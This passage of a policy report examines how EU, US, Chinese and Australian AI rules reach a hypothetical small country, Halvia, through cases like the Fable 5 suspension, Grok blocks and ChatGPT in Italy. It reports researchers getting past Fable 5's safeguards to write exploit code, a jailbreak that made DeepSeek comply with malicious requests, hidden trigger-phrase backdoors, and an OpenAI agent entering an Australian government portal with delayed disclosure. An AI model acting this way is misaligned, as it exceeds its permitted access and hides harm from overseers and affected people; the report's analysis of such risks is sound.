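| Tell visitors to a website that its chatbot is AI | €50,000 to work out where each visitor is | Almost nothing | One notice worldwide |

The saving from withholding documents grows with the number of customers outside Europe, while the cost of a second tier hardly changes. If only four of the 2,000 customers are Halvian, withholding documents from them saves €12,000 a year, too little to justify a second tier. But once a company has a second tier for the rest of the world, that tier includes Halvia by default. Giving Halvian customers the European documents on request would cost the developer very little.

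Halvia's own software firm, which sells its summary tool to Austrian hospitals, may be the company most likely to bring European rules to Halvia. If maintaining a separate Halvian version costs the firm €200,000 a year and saves it only €60,000, Halvian patients will get the Austrian version too.

A rule is much easier to confine to Europe if it affects a late stage of a product's development, as rules about labels or contracts do. Changing a basic feature early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call "early forking" in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, leaves a company with two sets of technology to maintain.

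### Is the safety in the model or in the paperwork?

Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing answers. Christoph (2026) argues that companies will apply the AI Act outside Europe less than they did the GDPR. To satisfy the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the documents around it differ. A developer can give its European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum.

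Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the Code of Practice operate on the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so whatever a signatory does to satisfy the code becomes its standard worldwide. Christoph partly agrees, accepting that frontier models may be an exception if the EU specifies what it wants early enough to influence how developers build them.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples, some of which change the model and some of which control access to it.

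| Measure | Where it operates | Hospital using a model over the internet | Bank running a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from training data | In the model | Benefits | Benefits |
| Training the model to refuse certain requests | In the model | Benefits | Benefits, unless fine-tuning weakens it |
| Filtering requests and answers | On the developer's servers | Benefits only if the developer keeps the filter on outside Europe | Does not benefit |
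| Opening access in stages, starting with vetted users | In the developer's accounts | Depends on the developer's policy for each market | Does not benefit once the weights are public |

Iradukunda is right about training but too sweeping about the rest, because a developer that relies on filters can comply with European rules without protecting Halvians. The argument about cost also needs correcting. Fine-tuning is cheap, so a developer could make a laxer model for other markets without repeating the expensive initial training. The cost of testing, hosting and updating two models indefinitely should deter it, as perhaps should the embarrassment of explaining why it had removed safeguards for Halvians.

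Christoph is right about documents, but a safer model may matter more to a patient than documents the hospital never reads. Mia Hoffman of Georgetown University expects the act to protect Americans because developers will probably release the same models in both markets, according to TechTarget. The same reasoning applies to Halvian users.

Researchers could use the new ban on sexual images to test whether companies apply European rules elsewhere. The amending regulation lists data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and usage restrictions as safeguards a supplier might use, and it doesn't forbid developers to build models capable of producing the banned images. From December 2026, researchers could send the same borderline requests from Austria and Halvia and compare the refusals. Identical refusals would suggest that the company had changed the model, or had at least chosen not to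 vary its filters by country.

### What companies have done so far

Supporters of a Brussels effect most often cite data that the Thomson Reuters Foundation collected on AI governance at 2,973 companies around the world. Of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. But Hajdari, who reports the findings, notes that only 13% of all the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cite the act. The 47% is therefore a share of only about 7% of the companies studied.

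$$2{,}973 \times 0.13 \times 0.53 \times 0.47 \approx 96$$

The 47% is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. About 34 of them (35%) are American. Nearly 40% are information technology firms, and another 29% are in communications and financial services. The foundation describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

The percentage of companies citing the act that are foreign is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the sample are foreign. If 2,000 of the 2,973 were outside the EU, European companies would be more than twice as likely to cite the act as foreign ones (11% compared with about 5%).

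Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the act, but it binds any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based, and many of them do. An American company that follows European law for its European customers is meeting a legal obligation. The Brussels effect begins when it treats its Halvian customers the same way, which the figures don't measure.

Citing a law also doesn't necessarily change what a company does. Foreign companies that cite the act do better than European ones on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. But only 12.4% of all the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how to do it. Human review is the safeguard a Halvian taxpayer would most want. Most of these companies use AI and don't train leading models, so the figures can't show whether anyone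 has changed a model.

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 successive versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025, for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They compared each version with the one before and sorted 3,463 edits by subject. New products and regulators' actions drove most of the changes, though developers often responded to regulators only after a delay.

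The study can't show whether the AI Act has had a Brussels effect, because the collection ends in the month when the act's duties for model developers began. The GDPR also mainly governs privacy policies, and a developer would describe its safety work in other documents. Tao and colleagues found that developers sometimes replace the names of specific laws with broader phrases, so a policy could respond to a law without naming it. The collection does support Christoph on one point, since OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, which suggests that at least one large developer finds it worthwhile to vary its documents by market.

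Even the GDPR, the standard example of the Brussels effect, has spread unevenly outside Europe. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Brookings noted that many websites worldwide adopted European rules on asking for consent. But when the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter examined the privacy policies of American online services for *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* (2022), he did not find that they had generally extended European data-protection rights to Americans. Companies can show everyone a consent banner cheaply, but a right to have one's data deleted costs them money each time someone uses it.

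Later European laws met more resistance. Some American companies responded to the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, by changing only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. The article still predicts that AI will be different, because running separate governance systems may prove too complex and legally risky. A company could also combine the two approaches, with one risk committee for the whole world and two sets of customer documents.

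### What people expected in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecasts in August 2022, and Brookings published its own the same year. Both worked from the Commission's original proposal, which contained no duties for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought legislators might add some, and those duties became the first part of the act to reach developers.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
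|---|---|
| Siegmann and Anderljung: companies will apply EU rules abroad for some high-risk AI, especially medical devices and some software for managing workers | The duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Siegmann and Anderljung: this is less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional | The duties start in December 2027 |
| Siegmann and Anderljung: developers of foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models, may make them meet EU requirements by default | Several large developers have signed all or part of the code; nobody has measured how far their models changed |
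| Brookings: AI in manufactured products and international platforms will follow EU rules widely, but local software will not | The main duties have not started |
| Brookings: most websites will tell all visitors that a chatbot is AI, while apps made for one country may not | The duty began in August 2026 |

Most of these forecasts are still untested because the EU postponed the duties they were about. The forecast about chatbots is the easiest to check, but counting chatbot labels worldwide would overstate the EU's influence. Chilean shopping sites began labelling their chatbots after a recommendation from Chile's own consumer agency.

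The reasoning behind Brookings' distinction between platforms and local software has held up well. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on one network of users, so running them under different rules in each country would be hard. A company that builds a separate hiring tool for each client can follow the act for its French client and skip the costly parts for its Halvian one. Halvia's hospitals buy this second kind of product, but it is built on a model that is shared worldwide like a platform, so they can expect much less European influence on the tool than on the model.

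The delay may also weaken the act's effect outside Europe. Some of the foreign companies that cited the act were probably preparing for August 2026, and a company with another 16 months has less reason to spend money on compliance anywhere.

### What reaches Halvia

| | Does it reach Halvia? |
|---|---|
| Training that makes the model safer | Probably, if the developer sells the same model everywhere |
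| Better containment of agents during tests | Yes, if European enforcement brings it about |
| Filters on the developer's servers | Only where the developer chooses to keep them on |
| The developer's technical documents | Possibly for the software firm, because it sells in Austria; otherwise only if the developer agrees |
| Reports of serious incidents | No; they go to the EU's AI Office |
| Fines and orders to withdraw a model | No; an order covers the European market |
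| A person's right to have a decision explained | No; the act covers affected people who are in the EU |

Halvia benefits from the safer model but can't rely on it. Its health authority has no right to ask which safeguards came from European law, and the developer can change any of them without notice. The banks have even less assurance, because the Chinese developer of their model may not follow the code, and the act exempts developers of openly licensed models from some documentation requirements unless the model carries systemic risk.

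Suppose an update makes the American model leave out patients' allergies, and patients die in Vienna and in the Halvian capital in the same week. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer has to report what it knows to the AI Office, which can demand documents, order a repair and impose a fine. The repair would probably reach both hospitals, since they use the same model. But neither the developer nor the AI Office has to tell Halvia's health authority anything, so the authority might spend months investigating a doctor for an error that officials in Brussels had already traced to the model.

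## What protection do American and Chinese rules give other countries?

Halvia's health authority can't count on hearing from Brussels, but the developers of its two models also answer to their own governments, which have far more power over them than Halvia does. Those governments could use that power to warn other countries about a faulty model, compensate foreign victims, or give other countries some influence over the rules, but they do very little of this. In June 2026 the US government ordered a company to withdraw two of the strongest models from all foreign nationals.

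### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The act also forbids misleading statements about those risks.

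Anyone, including Halvia's health authority, can read these documents on the developer's website. They are probably the most useful thing American law gives a foreign government.

Under the act, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger. The office can pass reports on to other American officials, but the public can't request them, and foreign governments have no right to see them. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports that leaves out names.

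The act also focuses on catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through something such as help with a weapon. A summary tool that endangered 40 Halvian patients a year, one at a time, would fall well outside this definition.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million for each violation, far less than the EU can fine a large developer. A Halvian patient would have to sue under ordinary injury law, probably in an American court.

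The federal government may remove even this limited protection. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed bar on state AI rules, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but if Congress or a court overrode SB 53, Halvia, which has no vote in the matter, could lose the published frameworks too.

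### Voluntary pledges in Washington

The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for reviewing these models is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked the president to publish it. While it stays secret, a foreign regulator can't tell what the American reviewers look for, so it can't rely on their approval.

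The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to four layers of checks. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

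The companies later agreed that by 31 December 2026 each should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. But they set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor hasn't started work.

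One promise in the accord would help other countries if the companies kept it. The companies agreed to make sure that their models don't hack or enter other people's systems in unintended ways. Better containment would protect a German wiki as well as an American one. But the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord gives the wiki's operators no right to a warning or compensation.

Foreign governments also have little say in future American and Chinese rules. At an AI summit in India in February, the American delegation promoted exports of American AI and rejected global governance of the technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 founding members. A country that joins could lose its place in American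 projects. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter telling partners that they can't take part in both Pax Silica, an American-led programme for AI supply chains, and "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. Reuters, which obtained the draft, couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

### Chinese rules cover the Chinese public

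China's main rules on generative AI are interim measures that took effect in August 2023. They require providers to use lawful training data, handle complaints and keep their services' output in line with "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

These duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a developer's work that never reaches that public. A Halvian bank that downloads a model isn't part of that public either, so the Chinese authorities don't have to warn it about a fault, and its customers can't complain to them under the measures.

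The bank may still benefit if the developer trained one model for both markets and removed harmful material from the data to satisfy Chinese regulators. But it would also get any changes the developer made to meet those regulators' political requirements. Such changes matter little for sorting complaints about overdraft fees, but a Halvian school using the same model to teach history would have to check for them.

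### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

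On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

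Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. According to his log, the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived (Willison, 2026).

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model tested could write the same code. If that is right, the order denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest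 in reaching that conclusion, and at first the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Americans regained access first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic restored it to some American organisations, but not yet to its international partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

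OpenAI faced similar pressure over a different model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* reports that there were 20, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request. It argues against making such a process permanent because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Other accounts say the government barred the release. The difference between a request and a ban matters legally, but a Halvian customer couldn't buy the model in either case.

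OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after the government approved the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the two sides as negotiating access to each model case by case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after these talks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Foreign buyers had no part in the talks.

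### Whose interests the order served

Halvians benefited from some of this. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and every Fable 5 user in the world got it. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

In the rest of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a common standard for the industry. No other government received such promises. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Lutnick as saying, when he announced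 the approval, that one of its purposes was to "strengthen America's lead". As commerce secretary he answers to American voters, so he would not be expected to put Halvian hospitals first.

The order was also a poor fit for the risk. The government feared that someone would bypass the model's safeguards and use it for hacking, which an American criminal could do as easily as a foreign one. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept access while a foreign engineer working on Anthropic's safeguards lost it.

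The damage abroad was probably small, because Fable 5 was three days old and few services could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models kept working. If the Halvian software firm had already moved its discharge-summary tool to Fable 5, it could have switched to an older model that evening. But the hospitals' earlier tests would not have applied to the replacement, so doctors would have had to compare another 3,000 drafts with the full records. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, or five days for twenty doctors who could each spare two and a half hours a day. Meanwhile, the wards would have had to write about 1,100 summaries a day by hand. If the order had covered every model the firm could use, they would have had to write almost 21,000 by hand before access returned.

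A second order of this kind could last longer. In June, American businesses lost the model too, so they had good reason to press for its return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If developers learn to tell Americans from foreigners, a future order could cut off Halvia without affecting American voters.

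Better contracts would protect countries that import AI only partly. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three dangers for them: suppliers can raise prices, ration access when computing power is short, or cut a country off altogether. Being able to switch vendors deals with the first, and buying from suppliers in several places eases the second. Leicht thinks importers can prepare for the third but can't fully avoid it. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers, because ordinary subscriptions give buyers few terms they can enforce. Even a good agreement wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in Halvia in June, because Anthropic had to obey its own government's order whatever it had promised its customers.

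### Models that nobody can switch off

Halvia's banks could have kept using their Chinese model if a similar order had applied to it, because they hold a copy on their own servers that neither Beijing nor the developer can reach. Brookings therefore suggests that middle powers keep open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as a fallback for when they lose access to others.

In exchange for this security, the banks have to install any repairs themselves and do without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. A government that orders a developer to withdraw an open model can stop new downloads from the official page, but it can't remove the copies people already have. This protects Halvia from a foreign government's order, but it also lets criminals keep using a model after a foreign regulator has ordered its withdrawal.

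A fallback is worth having even if it is worse than the main model. Suppose an open-weight model leaves out allergies twice as often as the hospitals' American one. Using the earlier figures, the American model endangers 40 patients a year, so the open model would endanger 80. Using the open model only during a 19-day interruption would endanger about two extra patients, while using it all year to avoid any interruption would endanger 40 extra. The fallback has to be ready and tested beforehand, though, or the wards will spend most of the interruption testing it.

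Leicht doubts that open models can be a country's main source of advanced AI. He argues that they are usually a generation behind the best models, and that companies struggle to earn money from their strongest work if they publish it. Chinese developers might also stop publishing once other countries depend on them. Even then, models that people had already downloaded would keep working, though they would become outdated. Running them also takes chips, and the American government claims control over some of those. Brookings notes that American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. A bank with its own servers could therefore keep its present model for years but struggle to buy the hardware for the next one.

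### The restrictions on DeepSeek

Halvia could decide that the banks' model is the problem because it is Chinese. Several governments restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek soon after its chatbot app spread around the world in January 2025.

| Place | What the authorities did | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it kept them |
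| Taiwan | The digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek | A Chinese product that could send information across the border and leak it |
| Australia | The home affairs department told government bodies to remove DeepSeek from their devices | Extensive data collection, and the risk that a foreign government could order the company to hand data over |
| South Korea | The privacy regulator had new downloads suspended; several ministries blocked the service on work computers | Shortcomings under Korean privacy law; worries about leaks of official information |

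Only Taiwan gave DeepSeek's nationality as a reason. Italy's regulator had treated an American company in much the same way in 2023, when it briefly forced ChatGPT offline, also over privacy. South Korea's regulator let downloads resume after DeepSeek changed its practices, which suggests that nationality was not its only concern. Australia's home affairs minister said that the ban was about risk, not the app's country of origin.

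A government can test directly for some risks but not others. An engineer can watch an app's network traffic and see where it sends data. No test can show what officials in the developer's country will demand from the company next year, so for a hosted chatbot the developer's home law is part of the danger. This applies to American services too. Halvia's hospitals send patient records to an American company, and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold, even on servers abroad. If Halvia made a rule against exposing health records to foreign governments, it would have to cover both American and Chinese services or explain why it trusted one country's services.

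With the banks' copy, by contrast, customers' complaints stay on servers in the Halvian capital. If the supervisor is worried about leaks, it can check that the servers don't send data out, and the developer's nationality makes almost no difference to that risk.

A supervisor can also test how readily a model complies with malicious requests, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did in 2025. The center reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Its parent department promotes American technology, so Halvia might want to repeat the test. It could do so because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A compliance rate as high as DeepSeek's would justify extra safeguards on any model, including an American one.

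Hidden instructions are the hardest problem to detect by testing. Someone who controls training could teach a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and then to write faulty code or ignore certain customers. Testers who don't know the phrase may never trigger it, however many ordinary requests they try. Here the developer's nationality is some evidence, since it bears on who could have pressed for such an instruction and why. The evidence is thin, but it may be enough to justify keeping a model away from the controls of a power station, where a single failure could be disastrous. For sorting complaints, the bank could limit the damage more cheaply by having staff read a random sample of the messages the model discards.

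A ban on Chinese models would also push the banks towards American ones, which the US government can switch off. A supervisor that restricts models by country of origin should consider that risk too.

### When dependence costs most

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argue that middle powers should be guided by how fast the best AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the strongest models and free or cheap ones. Fast or slow progress combined with a large or small gap gives four scenarios.

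They call fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, one or a few companies develop systems that rivals can't copy, and the American lead over China grows. The United States would then have the means and the motive to restrict access, and national security agencies would push to limit distribution of models far stronger at hacking than Mythos. They already see the beginnings of such a system in the June order. The other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations.

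For Halvia, the four combinations would have roughly these effects.

| | Large gap between the best models and cheap ones | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | A cut-off does the most harm, and the fallback falls further behind every month | A cut-off costs little, but hospitals must keep replacing and retesting their models |
| Slow progress | A cut-off hurts, but Halvia has time to negotiate access and improve its fallback | A cut-off is an inconvenience, and how well Halvian organisations use AI matters more than whose model they have |

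The gap also varies by task. Anthropic says there was no gap on the flaws in the Amazon report, because several older or cheaper models found them too. But it also says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. A model one generation old may be nearly as good as the newest at writing discharge summaries, so even in Chokepoint World the hospitals could manage with an open model if they had tested it.

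Halvia would lose most in cyber defence, because how good a defender's model needs to be depends on the model the attacker has. Leicht expects attackers to get near-leading models by stealing them, getting past their safeguards, or downloading open ones. If the Halvian port authority used a frontier model to find flaws in its systems and an order cut off its access for three weeks, a gang that had stolen a similar model, or held an account in an American's name, would keep searching for the flaws. In June the American defenders who used Mythos 5 regained access before Anthropic's partners abroad, and a Halvian port would have been last.

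## Can a small country make a foreign AI developer comply?

If Halvia's parliament passed a law regulating the American developer, the developer could comply, stop selling in Halvia, or keep selling there and ignore the law. Whether it would leave depends on what it earns in Halvia, what complying would cost, and how many other countries would then ask for the same thing.

### What Halvia is worth to the developer

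Suppose 120,000 Halvians each pay the developer €200 a year, and business customers pay another €6 million. That is €30 million in annual revenue, and if 30% of it is profit, the developer makes €9 million a year there.

Call that profit $\pi$ and the yearly cost of obeying $c$. If $n$ similar countries would copy the demand once the developer gave way, staying pays only if

$$\pi > c + nc$$

Suppose the developer expects ten countries of Halvia's size to copy it. Here are three demands, with invented costs.

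| Demand | Yearly cost | Halvia asks alone, and ten countries would copy it | All eleven ask at once and accept the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of documents and incident reports written for other regulators | €0.1 million per country | €1.1 million to keep €9 million: stays | €1.1 million to keep €99 million: stays |
| An outside test of each new version | €4 million | €44 million to keep €9 million: leaves | €4 million to keep €99 million: stays |
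| A model trained to a stricter standard | €30 million | Over €9 million even if nobody copies: leaves | €30 million to keep €99 million: stays |

The developer's €9 million from Halvia would easily cover a €4 million test if no other government were watching. The developer leaves because complying would lead ten other countries, where it now sells without any test, to demand tests costing another €40 million. If those ten countries demand tests at the same time as Halvia, leaving Halvia no longer prevents the other demands. Even eleven separate tests, at €44 million, would then be worth paying for.

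The countries have to agree on one standard, though. Training eleven models, each to a different national standard, would cost the developer €330 million, and it would leave all eleven countries instead.

These figures overstate Halvia's leverage if the developer is short of chips, because the developer could use the capacity freed by leaving Halvia to serve customers elsewhere. If it recovered two-thirds of the lost profit that way, leaving Halvia would cost it only €3 million a year, and leaving all eleven countries would cost €33 million, barely more than the stricter model would cost.

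Ignoring the law may be cheaper still. Halvia can fine a company in California, but the company has no assets in Halvia to seize, so its decision depends on whether it expects Halvia to block the service. If it puts the chance of a block at one in ten, ignoring the law has an expected cost of €0.9 million a year, less than the €1.1 million cost of handing over documents. The company also knows that a block would force Halvia's hospitals to write about 1,100 discharge summaries a day by hand.

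### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI hadn't told people what it collected, had no legal basis for training on their data, produced false information about some of them, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

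OpenAI made some changes worldwide, some for Europe and some only for Italy, and it did not retrain the model. It published a notice, readable anywhere in the world, about its training data. It gave people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data. Only Italian users had to confirm their age on a special welcome page. The Garante had also asked for a way to correct false statements about people, but OpenAI replied that correction was technically impossible for now and offered deletion instead.

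The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said it would appeal and called the fine almost 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, implying revenue of about €750,000. A company considering only that revenue might have stayed out of Italy. But the Garante was enforcing the GDPR, which binds companies throughout the EU, and within two weeks of its earlier order the EU's data protection authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to consider the whole European market. Halvia, acting under its own law, would have only its own market to bargain with.

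### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In January 2026, users were getting it to edit photographs to undress people, including children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, the first countries to do so, according to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. The Philippines soon followed, according to LexisNexis' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot*.

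X first limited image editing to paying users. TechSpot found that this stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its app, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed. On 14 January, according to DW, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. X would also stop Grok from generating new images of that kind, but only in places where they are illegal.

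Reports disagree about where Grok's image-editing ban applied. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes it as worldwide, while Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, describes it as local. The day after the ban, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images.

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January, after officials met X and the company confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, but wanted a written commitment from X. MARKETECH APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* reports that Indonesian officials use the commitment to check X's compliance and can reconsider their decision at any time.

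The two blocks clearly got X to attend meetings and make written promises, but it's harder to say that they changed Grok. X announced its main measures four days after Indonesia acted, but Britain was also pressing it, and the EU was close to opening the formal case described in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X based its geoblocking on each country's criminal law, so if Halvia had already banned such images, the policy would have covered Halvians without Halvia blocking anything.

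A block is attractive because local internet companies can carry it out and nobody has to collect a fine abroad. Malaysia could also block Grok without much disruption, since few Malaysian services would have depended on its pictures. If Halvia blocked the American model for the same 12 days, its hospitals would have to write about 13,000 summaries by hand. The more a country depends on a model, the less the developer has to fear a block. Halvia could more believably threaten to ban new contracts and leave existing ones alone. No block would affect the Chinese model that its banks have already downloaded.

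### Australia's conditions for entry

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI told the government months later. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect on systems minor but the delay "completely unacceptable".

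On 10 November the government announced a law for developers of the most advanced models. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, publish safety frameworks, and quickly report incidents to a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the portal incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has not set a date for introducing the bill.

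Less than a year earlier, Australia had shelved a plan for ten mandatory guardrails, a decision that pleased business, according to *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025). The standards that the Australian Government announced in July 2026 in *AI in Australia's interests* deal mainly with data centres' use of power and water and with artists' control over their work. The November plan, which followed a break-in at a government website, goes much further towards regulating the models themselves.

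The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* compares regulating AI to Australia's rules for social networks, which set conditions for doing business in the country. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. A platform can comply by closing Australian accounts and changing nothing elsewhere. Independent evaluators, by contrast, test a model that the developer sells everywhere, so if they find a fault and the developer repairs it, Halvians get the repair too. They would not get the incident reports, which go to Canberra.

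Social media also shows that copying another country's law may not produce the same result. In February 2021 Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week in protest at a law that would make it pay publishers, then restored it when the government agreed to changes. Canada passed a similar law in 2023, but this time Facebook's owner, Meta, removed news from its Canadian services, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The companies probably responded differently because news matters more to a search engine than to Facebook. Meta's refusal fits the calculation above, in which a company resists harder once it sees that each concession brings another request. Companies can also withdraw one service or group of users at a time. For example, iTnews reported Google's warning that another Australian bill could cut off under-18s from Gmail.

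The phrase "operating in Australia", used in *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026), may leave a gap. An agent can break into an Australian server on behalf of a developer with no Australian customers, and conditions on market entry give that developer no reason to comply. The Chinese developer of the Halvian banks' model may also have no reason to comply, because it publishes the model's weights and may earn nothing in Halvia.

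| Case | Changed for everyone | Changed only in some places | Did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A public notice about training data | A form for objecting, in Europe; an age check, in Italy | The trained model |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Editing of real people's photos through the Grok account, by most accounts | Generating new images of that kind, where the law forbids it | The separate Grok app, at first |
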